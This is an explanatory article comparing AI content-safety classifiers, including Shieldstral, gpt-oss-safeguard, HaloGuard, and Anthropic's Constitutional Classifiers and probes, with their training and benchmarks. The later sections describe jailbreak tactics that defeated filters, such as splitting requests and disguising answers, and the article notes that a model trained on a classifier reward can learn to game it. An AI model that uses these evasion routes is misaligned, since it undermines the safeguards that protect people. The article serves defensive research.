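- **The document** is the content to judge, which may be a prompt, a reply with its prompt, or an image with a caption.

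The software then reads two numbers from the model, z_yes and z_no, which measure how strongly it favours each answer as the next token. The score is

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose z_yes is 2.0 and z_no is 0.5. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39, exp(0.5) is 1.65, and the score is 7.39 / 9.04, or 0.82. The default threshold of 0.5 requires "yes" to be more likely than "no", so the software treats the content as a violation. The score depends only on the gap between z_yes and z_no, which is 1.5 here. A threshold of 0.9 would require a gap of about 2.2, so this content would pass. ShieldGemma's formula gives the same result at the settings Google used for its published tests.

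Mistral calls the score calibrated, which usually means that about 80 percent of items scored near 0.8 are violations. F1 scores at a single threshold don't measure calibration, so a developer who wants to use the score as a probability should test it on their own content.

Asking one question at a time requires many requests when a policy has many parts. In the *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* model card, Mistral AI tells developers to send one query per policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* applied the rules of the social network Bluesky with ten requests per post, one for each harm label, and included the full policy in the instruction field each time. A flagged post received the label with the highest score. A developer who needs only an overall verdict can list all the categories in the instruction and ask once whether the content is unsafe.

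### Building 54 million training examples

Shieldstral can't reason at length, so its training had to teach it to base its answers on the question. Mistral used about 54.1 million samples, each pairing a piece of content with a question, so one comment can appear many times. Of these, 45.2 million came from open text datasets, a language model generated 4.4 million, and 4.5 million involved images.

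Some of the open datasets mark text only as safe or unsafe, others use long lists of harms, and they differ in how strict they are. Mistral wrote a converter for each dataset to turn its labels into yes-or-no questions. The converter also put the dataset's strictness into the instruction, so examples from a set of attacks on chatbots came with a strict instruction and examples from a set about response quality came with a lenient one. Mistral varied the wording of the instructions and questions, and used an open language model to remove samples whose labels looked wrong.

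The most important technique is the contrastive pair. For example, a comment that promotes violence but contains no sexual content is paired with one question about violence and another about sexual content. The right answer to the first is "yes" and to the second "no", although the comment is still harmful. A model that has learned only to recognise unpleasant text will get one of the two wrong.

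Mistral used a language model to make harder pairs. It gave the model a harmless text and two closely related categories, and asked it to rewrite the text to violate the first category but not the second, and to write a question about each. The rewrite forms a "yes" example with the first question and a "no" example with the second. These 4.4 million samples draw on 73 narrow categories.

To check whether this worked on unfamiliar policies, the team wrote a second taxonomy of 52 narrow categories with different names and boundaries. This time, the team kept the question the same within each pair and changed the text. For example, the language model rewrote a harmless text asking about controlling gravity with the mind in two ways, one describing physical violence and the other a kidnapping. When the question is about physical harm, Shieldstral should answer "yes" only for the first version.

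The team ran a validation version of this test after each stage of training. The last row of the table is a baseline that shows what a classifier would score by flagging every item, given that about 62 percent of the items were violations.

| Training stage | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B, no safety training | 37.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open datasets | 62.7 | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
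| Open datasets and generated pairs | 77.6 | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Final blend of three versions | 86.1 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 |
| Flag everything | 62.2 | 62.2 | 100 | 76.7 |

Calvi and colleagues take the F1 of 61.1 as a sign that open datasets alone let the model generalise to policies it has never seen. That interpretation is generous, because flagging everything would have scored higher on F1 and almost the same on accuracy. The model had learned something, since 91 percent of its flags were right, but it missed more than half of the violations. Adding the generated pairs fixed this but caused more false alarms.

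Mistral recovered the lost precision without further training by blending the weights of three models: 60 percent from the version trained on everything, 30 percent from the version trained only on open data, and 10 percent from Ministral's ordinary instruction-following model. The final Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3 on the separate test set, which Mistral generated with different language models.

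### How the two compare

Calvi and colleagues report an average F1 of 84.9 across the text benchmarks for both Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at its highest reasoning effort, but scores differ widely between tests.

| Test (F1) | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 84.1 | 79.8 |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| Aegis v2, responses | 87.2 | 75.2 |
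| RTP-LX, prompts in 28 languages | 70.3 | 83.9 |
| New policies | 91.3 | 94.1 |

Mistral ran all of these tests, but its figures for gpt-oss-safeguard look fair. OpenAI reported 79.9 on ToxicChat and 82.9 on the moderation set for the same model. The 12-point gap on Aegis v2 deserves more caution, because Mistral used the validation part of that dataset to choose how to blend its three models.

The 3-point lead of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard on new policies understates its advantage, because Mistral designed the test and built it with a technique close to the one it had used to train Shieldstral. Calvi and colleagues attribute the lead partly to the model's size and partly to its reasoning, which lets it break an unfamiliar policy into more familiar ones.

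Fixed-taxonomy classifiers struggled on the same test because the items that should pass are also harmful, but in a different way. On the questions about physical harm, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 62.6, against 90.0 for Shieldstral and 91.4 for gpt-oss-safeguard. ShieldGemma reached 87.4, better than its training on a handful of harms would suggest. It receives one policy in each request, which seems to have been enough for it to tell many related harms apart.

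Shieldstral's main weakness on text is its uneven performance across languages. It slightly beat gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on English prompts (91.4 to 87.7) but fell behind on Arabic (77.9 to 83.9) and Indonesian (55.5 to 78.5). Mistral AI lists Arabic, but not Indonesian, among the model's 12 supported languages. It also warns that the model is less reliable on very long documents and on disguised text, such as encoded or transliterated messages.

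Shieldstral can classify images, which OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard cannot read. It averaged an F1 of 83.8 on three image benchmarks, ahead of the next best model, OmniGuard, at 77.6. Llama Guard 4, which was trained mainly on conversations, averaged below 40, and two of the three benchmarks consist of images alone.

The speed difference comes almost entirely from the length of the answer, because Shieldstral stops after one step. Each step takes roughly the same amount of compute, since gpt-oss-safeguard-20b uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and Shieldstral about 3 billion. Shieldstral would therefore be better for checking every message in a live chat, and gpt-oss-safeguard for reviewing a few hundred difficult cases a day under a complicated policy. The two would also work well in sequence, with Shieldstral as the first stage.

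Neither model appears to have a successor yet. OpenAI's latest classifier, described in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026), is a separate tool for detecting child sexual abuse material. Other developers have released classifiers that can reason about a custom policy, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. It has 4 billion parameters and beat both models on the physical-harm questions with an F1 of 94.2.

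Two papers from autumn 2026 present different classifiers called AdaGuard. The September paper, *AdaGuard* (2026), describes a model with 8 billion parameters that had higher accuracy and F1 than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on AdaptiveSafety, a set of custom policies, though GPT-5.2 caught more of the violations (93.8 percent against 82.2). GPT-5.2 was ahead on another set, DynaBench. In the October paper, *AdaGuard* (2026), the developer supplies the policy when the model runs, as with gpt-oss-safeguard.

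### Policies as something to share

With a classifier that reads a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, a company can share its rules by publishing a text file, without sharing a model. To share its rules for a fixed-taxonomy classifier, it had to share labelled data or weights.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* introduced policies for six risks to teenagers: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI wrote them as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, with advice from everyone.ai and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families. The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* reported that OpenAI had faced lawsuits over the previous year from the families of young people who died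 after long interactions with ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* puts each policy in its own folder with a matching file of test examples. A developer picks a policy, sends it to the model with the content, and connects the resulting labels to the product's handling of flagged messages. If the developer rewrites a rule, perhaps to let a history app discuss battles, rerunning the test file shows whether the classifier now misses things it used to catch. Developers therefore still need labelled examples, but for checking the policy rather than training a model.

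OpenAI says the policies also work with other reasoning models, so a developer could use them with a competitor's product. Using them with Shieldstral would take some adaptation, such as putting the policy in the instruction field and asking a separate question about each kind of violation. Others can write policies too, and everyone.ai has produced one on a different kind of risk, in which a young user comes to rely too much on a chatbot or treats it as an exclusive relationship.

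Outsiders had begun experimenting a few months earlier. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, describes a hackathon in San Francisco in December 2025 where 75 participants tested policies and models, many of them using gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST, a non-profit that builds open safety tools, organised it with OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One project tested policies and prompts in languages other than English for use in humanitarian aid. Another had the model judge controversial statements without a policy, to find out what preferences it already had. Those preferences matter because no written policy covers every case, and they may decide the rest.

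The teen policies have no published accuracy figures, and OpenAI describes them as a starting point for developers to adapt. They draw on its internal experience but leave out parts of its internal policies. OpenAI keeps both the fuller set of rules and the stronger Safety Reasoner for its own products.

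## Why a text filter can be separated from the model it guards

A company can give its safety classifier to a rival and keep its chatbot secret only if the classifier is separable, so that it needs none of the chatbot's weights, training data or training system. Separability rests on four premises, and a classifier can meet some of them and fail others:

- *Interface.* The classifier needs only text, so a developer can swap the guarded model and keep the classifier.
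- *Training.* The classifier learns from labelled content. Its maker does not need the guarded model's pretraining data, its training system or its reward models, which score its answers during post-training.
- *Policy.* People can write the rules down in a document that is part of neither model.
- *Maintenance.* A developer can replace the classifier without retraining the guarded model.

### How text classifiers meet the premises

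Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral take a prompt or a reply as text and process it the same way whether a Llama model, a GPT model or a person wrote it. Companies rely on this when they test classifiers. The questions in ToxicChat came from users of an open-source chatbot, and Meta, Google, OpenAI and Mistral have all used them to test classifiers meant for other products. Connecting a filter to a model is slightly harder when the filter checks a reply as it is being generated. The token-by-token version of Qwen3Guard needs text split into tokens the way Qwen's own models split it, so if the guarded model splits text differently, the software has to rebuild the text and split it again.

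Outsiders have built classifiers without access to the inside of any company's main model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one from Astroware AI, which fine-tuned Alibaba's public Qwen3.5 to check prompts. Astroware wrote 46 policies, divided them into 2,940 narrow subcategories and generated examples for each. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. A request for a phishing email might be paired with a request for a lesson on spotting one. The smallest version has 0.8 billion parameters and averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven English prompt benchmarks. Alibaba's largest Qwen3Guard classifier is ten times that size and averages 90.0 on the same benchmarks, even when the Qwen team counts its better mode on each. Astroware ran its own tests, but it evidently matched Alibaba's classifier without any frontier company's training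 data.

Even older classifiers that could not read a policy were built from a written one. OpenAI explains that people labelled thousands of examples under a written policy, and the classifier learned from the examples without seeing the policy. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy is included in the request. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and HaloGuard both start with a written "constitution" of forbidden and permitted content, from which a language model generates the training examples. No written policy settles every borderline case, and a trained classifier also learns from its labellers' decisions on the unsettled ones. A company that publishes only the written text therefore shares slightly less than its full policy.

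Maintenance is a practical reason to use a separate classifier. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, a developer can update, calibrate, monitor and deploy the safety layer independently of the assistant. When Anthropic's classifiers blocked too many harmless requests in preliminary experiments, the researchers added the wrongly blocked topics to the constitution's list of harmless content and retrained only the classifiers, which reduced the false alarms.

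### Refusal training changes the guarded model itself

*IntentionReasoner* (2025) distinguishes guard models, which are separate and lightweight, from safety alignment, which trains the language model directly. Refusal training is a form of safety alignment, and it meets only the policy premise.

The Qwen team's experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small general model, shows why a text filter can be separated from the model it guards. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team had the model write eight answers to each of a large set of harmful prompts. The team dropped every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because those gave the training no difference to learn from. That left 13,700 examples for the mode in which the model reasons before it answers. A training algorithm then adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

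Little of this carries over to another model. The choice of prompts depended on what Qwen3-4B sometimes got wrong, the training needed its weights, and the result was a new version of Qwen3-4B. Another company could reuse the method but would have to run the training again on its own model. When a developer switches models, the new model's refusals replace the old ones.

Changing a model's refusals later requires more training, which can affect unrelated abilities. After the Qwen team's safety training, the model's score in reasoning mode fell from 55.9 to 51.2 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from 65.6 to 63.5 on competition mathematics. Its win rate in a general chat comparison rose from 13.7 to 16.6 percent. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but a company would have to test the whole model again to find out. Changing a separate classifier doesn't alter the model's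 answers to science questions, though the classifier may block some by mistake.

The rules behind refusals can still be written in a separate document. OpenAI says its main reasoning models now "learn our safety policies directly" and reason about them, an approach it calls deliberative alignment.

### What a released classifier can reveal

Even if OpenAI trains its main models on the same policies, and the classifier reasons over them in a similar way, publishing the classifier might reveal only two things about their training. These are the policy text and the general idea of rewarding a model for reaching the judgement an expert would reach. OpenAI can cut sensitive parts from a policy before publishing it, as it did with its policies for teenagers. The general idea was already public. *RSafe* (2025) appeared four months before gpt-oss-safeguard and describes using reinforcement learning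 to train a classifier to reason, with correct labels as the only reward and no examples of good reasoning to copy. The details of OpenAI's own method, which might matter more to a rival, are still private.

The classifier's base model is a more serious problem. Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's pretraining intact, so someone with a classifier's weights could train it back towards a general assistant. A company that fine-tuned a classifier from an unreleased model and released its weights would in effect have published the original model.

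Meta, Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral built their classifiers from open-weight models, so they could release them without giving away a proprietary model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, which it offers only as a service. Anthropic has not released the weights of its constitutional classifiers, and doing so would mean giving away close relatives of Claude. But starting from an open-weight model probably makes a classifier somewhat worse, because a company's best model is usually not its public one.

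Private data might make a better classifier too. A company with a popular chatbot sees how real people phrase harmful requests and which tricks they try. *HaloGuard 1.0* concedes that prompts written freely by a language model tend to be clean and uniform in style, so a classifier can score higher on them than it would on real traffic. Astroware addressed this by imitating the style of real text collections. However, Mistral drew most of Shieldstral's training data from open datasets, and *Shieldstral* concludes that a small model trained on many merged datasets can match or beat much larger models with fixed taxonomies.

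These results show that a company can build a good classifier without its users' conversations, but not how much those conversations would improve it, because public benchmarks don't contain the private traffic where a difference would appear. The training premise is only that a good classifier is possible without such data, so the objection doesn't refute it.

### A filter distilled from a private model's labels

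In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) labels many examples, and a smaller model (the student) learns to give the same labels. Suppose a company has its best unreleased model label a million prompts and trains a small public model on the labels. The student still reads ordinary text and applies a written policy, and a developer can replace it at any time. But nobody outside the company can reproduce its training, because they can't produce those labels.

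A filter's dependence on a private teacher model is less of a problem if the teacher is available through a paid API, since others can then buy its judgements. Google released ShieldGemma 2 even though its labels came from Gemini, whose weights are private.

Google could do so because labels contain very little information about the teacher model. A label of "safe" or "unsafe" is one bit, so a million labels come to at most 125 kilobytes. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 16 gigabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. Some developers use soft labels, which give the teacher's degree of confidence as a number, such as 0.93. Anthropic's researchers trained a further classifier on soft labels from the classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4. At 16 bits per label, a million soft labels would take up 2 megabytes.

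The labels show where the teacher draws the line between harmful and harmless. An attacker who downloads the student can search for harmful prompts that it misses, and some of those may also get past the teacher. This security risk would exist even if the labels revealed nothing about how the company trains its models.

Distillation from a public teacher breaks none of the premises. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, then trained a range of small students on the result, as described in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. The smallest student that works as a language model flagged 3.8 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8 percent for the teacher, although the teacher did better on a cleaner test set. Another student classifies a prompt in about 24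 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Anyone can download the teacher and rebuild the training set from its public sources.

The prompts included 22,332 from public datasets whose licences forbid commercial use or restrict how people share work based on them. The team therefore trained one set of models without these prompts, for products, and another with them, for research.

### A filter reused as a training reward

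A developer can also use a classifier's score to train a model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) sets the reward for a response to the classifier's probability for "safe" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". ShieldGemma's and Shieldstral's scores are calculated in essentially the same way.

A reward for safety alone pushed the Qwen team's model to refuse almost everything, so developers add other terms to the reward. In the team's hybrid reward, a separate model scores each answer for helpfulness. If Qwen3Guard classifies the answer as a refusal, the reward is at most −5, and if it classifies the answer or the reasoning as unsafe, at most −10. An answer with a helpfulness score of 3 therefore gets a reward of 3 only if Qwen3Guard finds neither a refusal nor unsafe content.

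*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) also uses Qwen3Guard, but with a different scoring scheme. A safe output earns 1.5 points if the prompt is harmful. If the prompt is merely sensitive, a safe output earns 0.5 points, plus another 1.0 if the model answers instead of refusing.

If a classifier is used as a training reward, replacing it no longer fixes its errors, because training builds its judgements into the guarded model's weights. Suppose a classifier wrongly treats some medical questions as unsafe. If a product uses it only as a filter, the developer can fix the error by replacing the classifier. A model trained on its rewards will keep avoiding those questions until someone retrains it. Using a classifier to remove harmful text from training data has a similar effect, because the model never learns from the removed text,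 and switching to a better classifier later doesn't change that.

A company that uses a classifier to reward its main model can still build and release the classifier separately, but doing so publishes part of its training system. Alibaba published both Qwen3Guard and the hybrid reward formula, though its experiment used a small model.

A classifier used as a reward is also a weaker check on the model afterwards. Training may teach the model to give answers that the classifier wrongly accepts, and the same classifier would then miss them in the product. The Qwen team used two other judges instead of Qwen3Guard to measure the results of its own training. After the model was trained with the hybrid reward, WildGuard rated 98.1 percent of its direct answers safe, while a large Qwen model rated 86.5 percent safe. A developer who wants both uses can reward the model with one classifier and filter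 its output with another.

### A filter that needs the guarded model's hidden reasoning

Harmful details can appear in a reasoning model's chain of thought even if the final answer leaves them out. Some companies show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. Customers who rent such a model through an API can't run a filter that needs the full reasoning, because that text never leaves the company's servers. Only the company that runs the model can use the filter on it, though a rival could still use the same filter on its own model's reasoning.

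Accuracy might suffer, though, because reasoning is harder to classify than ordinary replies. The Qwen team collected several reasoning models' reasoning and answers to prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and had people label them. The table compares F1 scores on this labeled set with scores on BeaverTails' ordinary replies.

| Classifier | Ordinary replies | Reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|
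| Qwen3Guard (4 billion parameters, strict mode) | 86.6 | 84.0 |
| PolyGuard | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 68.6 | 59.3 |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says reasoning is hard to classify because it is long, informal and unstructured. Qwen3Guard had an advantage because its team trained it on reasoning from open models such as DeepSeek-R1. Other developers can collect the same kind of text, so Qwen3Guard's training does not depend on access to a private model. A filter that a company trained on its own model's private reasoning would depend on such access.

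An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal numerical states instead of its text. Unlike a text filter, it can't be separated from the model it guards, because its input exists only inside that model.

### Published views on which safety tools companies can share

Researchers who warn against sharing safety work are often thinking of methods that change the main model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that some safety techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also improve a model's performance. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) says that government AI safety institutes face a similar problem when deciding what to share. Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research because making systems safer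 also makes them more reliable. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says that giving such results to competitors might put a company at a commercial disadvantage.

These warnings apply well to refusal training but much less to a text classifier, unless a developer also uses the classifier as a reward.

Bucknall and colleagues recount a Cold War precedent for cooperation between rivals. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to cause harm. They do not assess classifiers separately,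 but a classifier built from a public model and public data raises little concern on the first three counts. The risk of harm is less clear, because attackers can download the classifier and study it for as long as they like.

Others argue for sharing much more. In *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI*, the research institute Ai2 commits to opening all its data, models and evaluation techniques because it believes no single institute can solve the safety problem alone. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, wants leading companies to exchange alignment methods so that they adopt effective techniques sooner and avoid repeating each other's work. He warns that US antitrust law may deter them, partly because regulators may object when competitors share commercially sensitive information. A public release should raise fewer of these concerns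 because it involves no private deal between competitors.

A release is also permanent, so the maker cannot take the weights back if they turn out to reveal more than it expected. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST welcomes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw.

Training data may be more revealing than weights. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warned that datasets and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans and technical infrastructure. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, in which people in the self-driving car industry said that how a company collects, stores and annotates its data can reveal key parameters of its machine-learning models. A company can limit this risk by publishing a classifier without its training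 set, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard.

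## When the filter reads the model's internal states: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has built both kinds of filter for Claude, its family of language models. The first Constitutional Classifiers, described in January 2025, read only text. The version described a year later starts with an activation probe, which reads Claude's internal states. This change greatly reduced the compute needed to run the system, but made it harder to share.

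### Training filters from a written constitution

Anthropic built the classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give information its developer trained it to withhold. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every harmful question in a field. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon needs correct answers at many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous than a universal one.

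The training data comes from a constitution, a list of rules in plain language. *Constitutional Classifiers* prints an example about chemical weapons. Its harmful side covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. Its harmless side lists topics such as common medicines, cooking and school lab work, because a classifier needs examples of permitted chemistry to avoid flagging all chemistry. Anthropic turned the rules into training data in five steps:

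1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse, wrote questions on every topic in the constitution, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. The team varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. A model wrote new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
5. The team added harmless conversations collected from contractors. It did not use its customers' conversations for this.

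Anthropic then fine-tuned one Claude model as an input filter and another as an output filter. The output filter received only the reply. After each token, it scored how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and the software stopped the reply if the score passed a threshold.

Training the output filter was awkward because each label applied to a whole reply, while the filter had to give a score at every token. Training on each token's own score was stable. But in use the highest score so far is what counts, because the software cannot take back a decision to stop. The team therefore trained on a mixture:

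p = (1 − ω) × (score at this token) + ω × (highest score so far)

The weight ω started at 0 and rose to 1 over the first three quarters of training. If the current score is 0.2 and the highest so far is 0.9, p is 0.2 when ω is 0, 0.55 when ω is 0.5, and 0.9 when ω is 1.

### How well the first filters worked

Anthropic first tested a prototype fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it guarded. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for use in a product.

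The better-known figures come from a second system, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for the filters and a longer list of harmless topics. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They added 23.7 percent to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real conversations. The jailbreaks in this test were automated, so the result is weaker evidence about determined human attackers. Anthropic also acknowledges that one person found a universal jailbreak for the first generation in a bug bounty programme.

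The separate filters provided nearly all the protection in a test on a sample of prompts from the human attackers. A helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of the prompts. This starting rate was probably low because the attackers had reworded many questions into milder ones. Refusal training reduced it only to 14 percent, while adding the input filter reduced it to 2 percent and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5 percent.

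### What Anthropic published and what it kept

Anthropic published the method in some detail, including the example constitution, the training formula and a list of practical tips. One tip is to remove off-topic answers from the generated data because they make the classifier worse. Another is to check that each invented attack works on a helpful-only model before using the attack for training.

Anthropic has not released the classifiers' weights. It has given two reasons for withholding information, though neither is specifically about weights. The 2025 paper omits some details "to preserve system security". *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, omits the architecture of their largest model "for commercial reasons".

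Both reasons would apply to releasing the weights. Attackers could test prompts on a private copy, and because each filter is a fine-tuned Claude model, the weights would reveal that model's architecture.

### HaloGuard: an outside rebuild

In July 2026, Astroware AI showed with HaloGuard 1.0 that the method also works with a public base model. The classifier has open weights and comes in two sizes, 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

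Anthropic's constitutions covered weapons of mass destruction. Astroware's constitution has 46 policies, of which 29 cover a wide range of harms and 17 cover ordinary topics such as education and programming. The resulting dataset has 1.26 million prompts, of which about 35 percent are harmful, 48 percent are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17 percent are everyday requests. Training the smaller model took eight hours on two H100 graphics processors, so Anthropic's paper would be more useful than its weights to a rival that wants this type of filter.

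The smaller model has an average F1 of 90.9, a false positive rate of 4.3 percent and a miss rate of 9.5 percent. The larger one has an average F1 of about 92. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives conflicting error rates for the larger model, with false positives at 4.7 percent in one place and 3.5 percent in another, so the benefit of the extra size is unclear.

The Astroware team reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's errors and concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in 51 percent of them. After correcting those labels, it puts the smaller model's miss rate at 3.1 percent. The team judged the labels by its own constitution, so some of the labels it called wrong may reflect a stricter labeling policy.

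The weakest results are in other languages. The smaller model flags 68.5 percent of harmless prompts in a group of Indian languages and 62.7 percent in a group of Southeast Asian ones. The larger model does only slightly better.

HaloGuard 1.0 reproduces Anthropic's training method but lacks comparable evidence of robustness. Anthropic paid skilled people to spend thousands of hours attacking its filters. Astroware runs its own weekly attacks, but by July it had not run them long enough to publish a record of improvement.

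HaloGuard 1.0 checks only prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a later companion that checks replies token by token. It is an exchange classifier, meaning it reads the prompt along with the reply, and it has 0.8 billion parameters. The software stops the reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70.

The first version made almost no use of the replies. In its training data, 98 percent of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token, so the model could do well by classifying the prompt alone. The team tested this with 332 pairs of replies, each with a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt. The model flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9 percent of pairs, both answers in 45.8 percent, and neither in 40.4 percent.

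To fix this, the team wrote about 106,000 new replies in matched pairs. About half of the harmful replies start safely and turn harmful partway through. The team trained a copy of the model on these pairs, then averaged its weights with the original's. F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38 percent.

The final model still misses 19.5 percent of harmful replies and flags 14.3 percent of harmless ones. Its F1 score is probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the content of the new examples partly by studying the model's errors on the same six benchmarks, although it kept the test items out of the training data.

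### From two filters to one cascade

By the time Astroware released its first filter, Anthropic had replaced its own two-filter design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains that attackers had found ways to exploit the gap between the filters. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to put back together. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74 percent normally, but 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. Anthropic expected attackers to find versions that reduced the model's capability less.

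The first change was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then keeps checking the reply in the context of the prompt as the model writes it. The team used its existing input classifier for this, with no special training.

The new classifier cost 50 percent more than the two filters, so Anthropic split the work into two stages. A small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10 percent of them to a larger one. The small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the larger one, but because it read every exchange, it accounted for about three-quarters of the total cost. Anthropic replaced it with a probe to save money.

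### How the probe works

When Claude processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model needs them to choose the next token, so they already exist and cost nothing extra. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

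Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Suppose a model had only three activations, 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, and the probe's weights were 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9, with b equal to −1.0. The total would be 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 − 1.0 = 1.0, and p would be 0.73. Anthropic's probe uses the activations from every layer, because using fewer layers let more attacks through.

The team made two changes to the training. It averaged the total over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token could not trigger a flag, and it gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. If two replies open with the same harmless sentence and only one then turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 0.5, because half the replies containing it are labelled harmful. With the new weighting, the probe can give the opening a low score and still learn from the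 harmful part.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe nearly matched a classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

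### The combined system

The final system works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously as Claude writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a text classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. This happens for about 5.5 percent of traffic.
3. The software combines the two totals, before σ turns them into probabilities, as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.
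4. If the combined score is too high, the system refuses.

Suppose the probe's total is 3, which alone would give a 95 percent probability of harm, and the classifier's is −1, which alone would give 27 percent. The combined total is 1.2, which gives 77 percent.

The team combined the scores because the two kinds of filter tend to make different mistakes. Pairing the probe with a small text classifier helped much more than pairing two text classifiers.

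The table shows the four designs in the order Anthropic tried them. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Compute, relative to the two filters | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
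| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak for it. The team measured the 0.05 percent refusal rate by running the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

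The cost savings are clear, but the other gains are less certain. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38 percent for its 2025 system to 0.05 percent, but the drop is about a third against the newer version of the two-filter system in the table. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the two-filter system's rate. This is encouraging, but with counts this small it could be partly luck. Although nobody in the bounty programme fully broke the third system, expert attackers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

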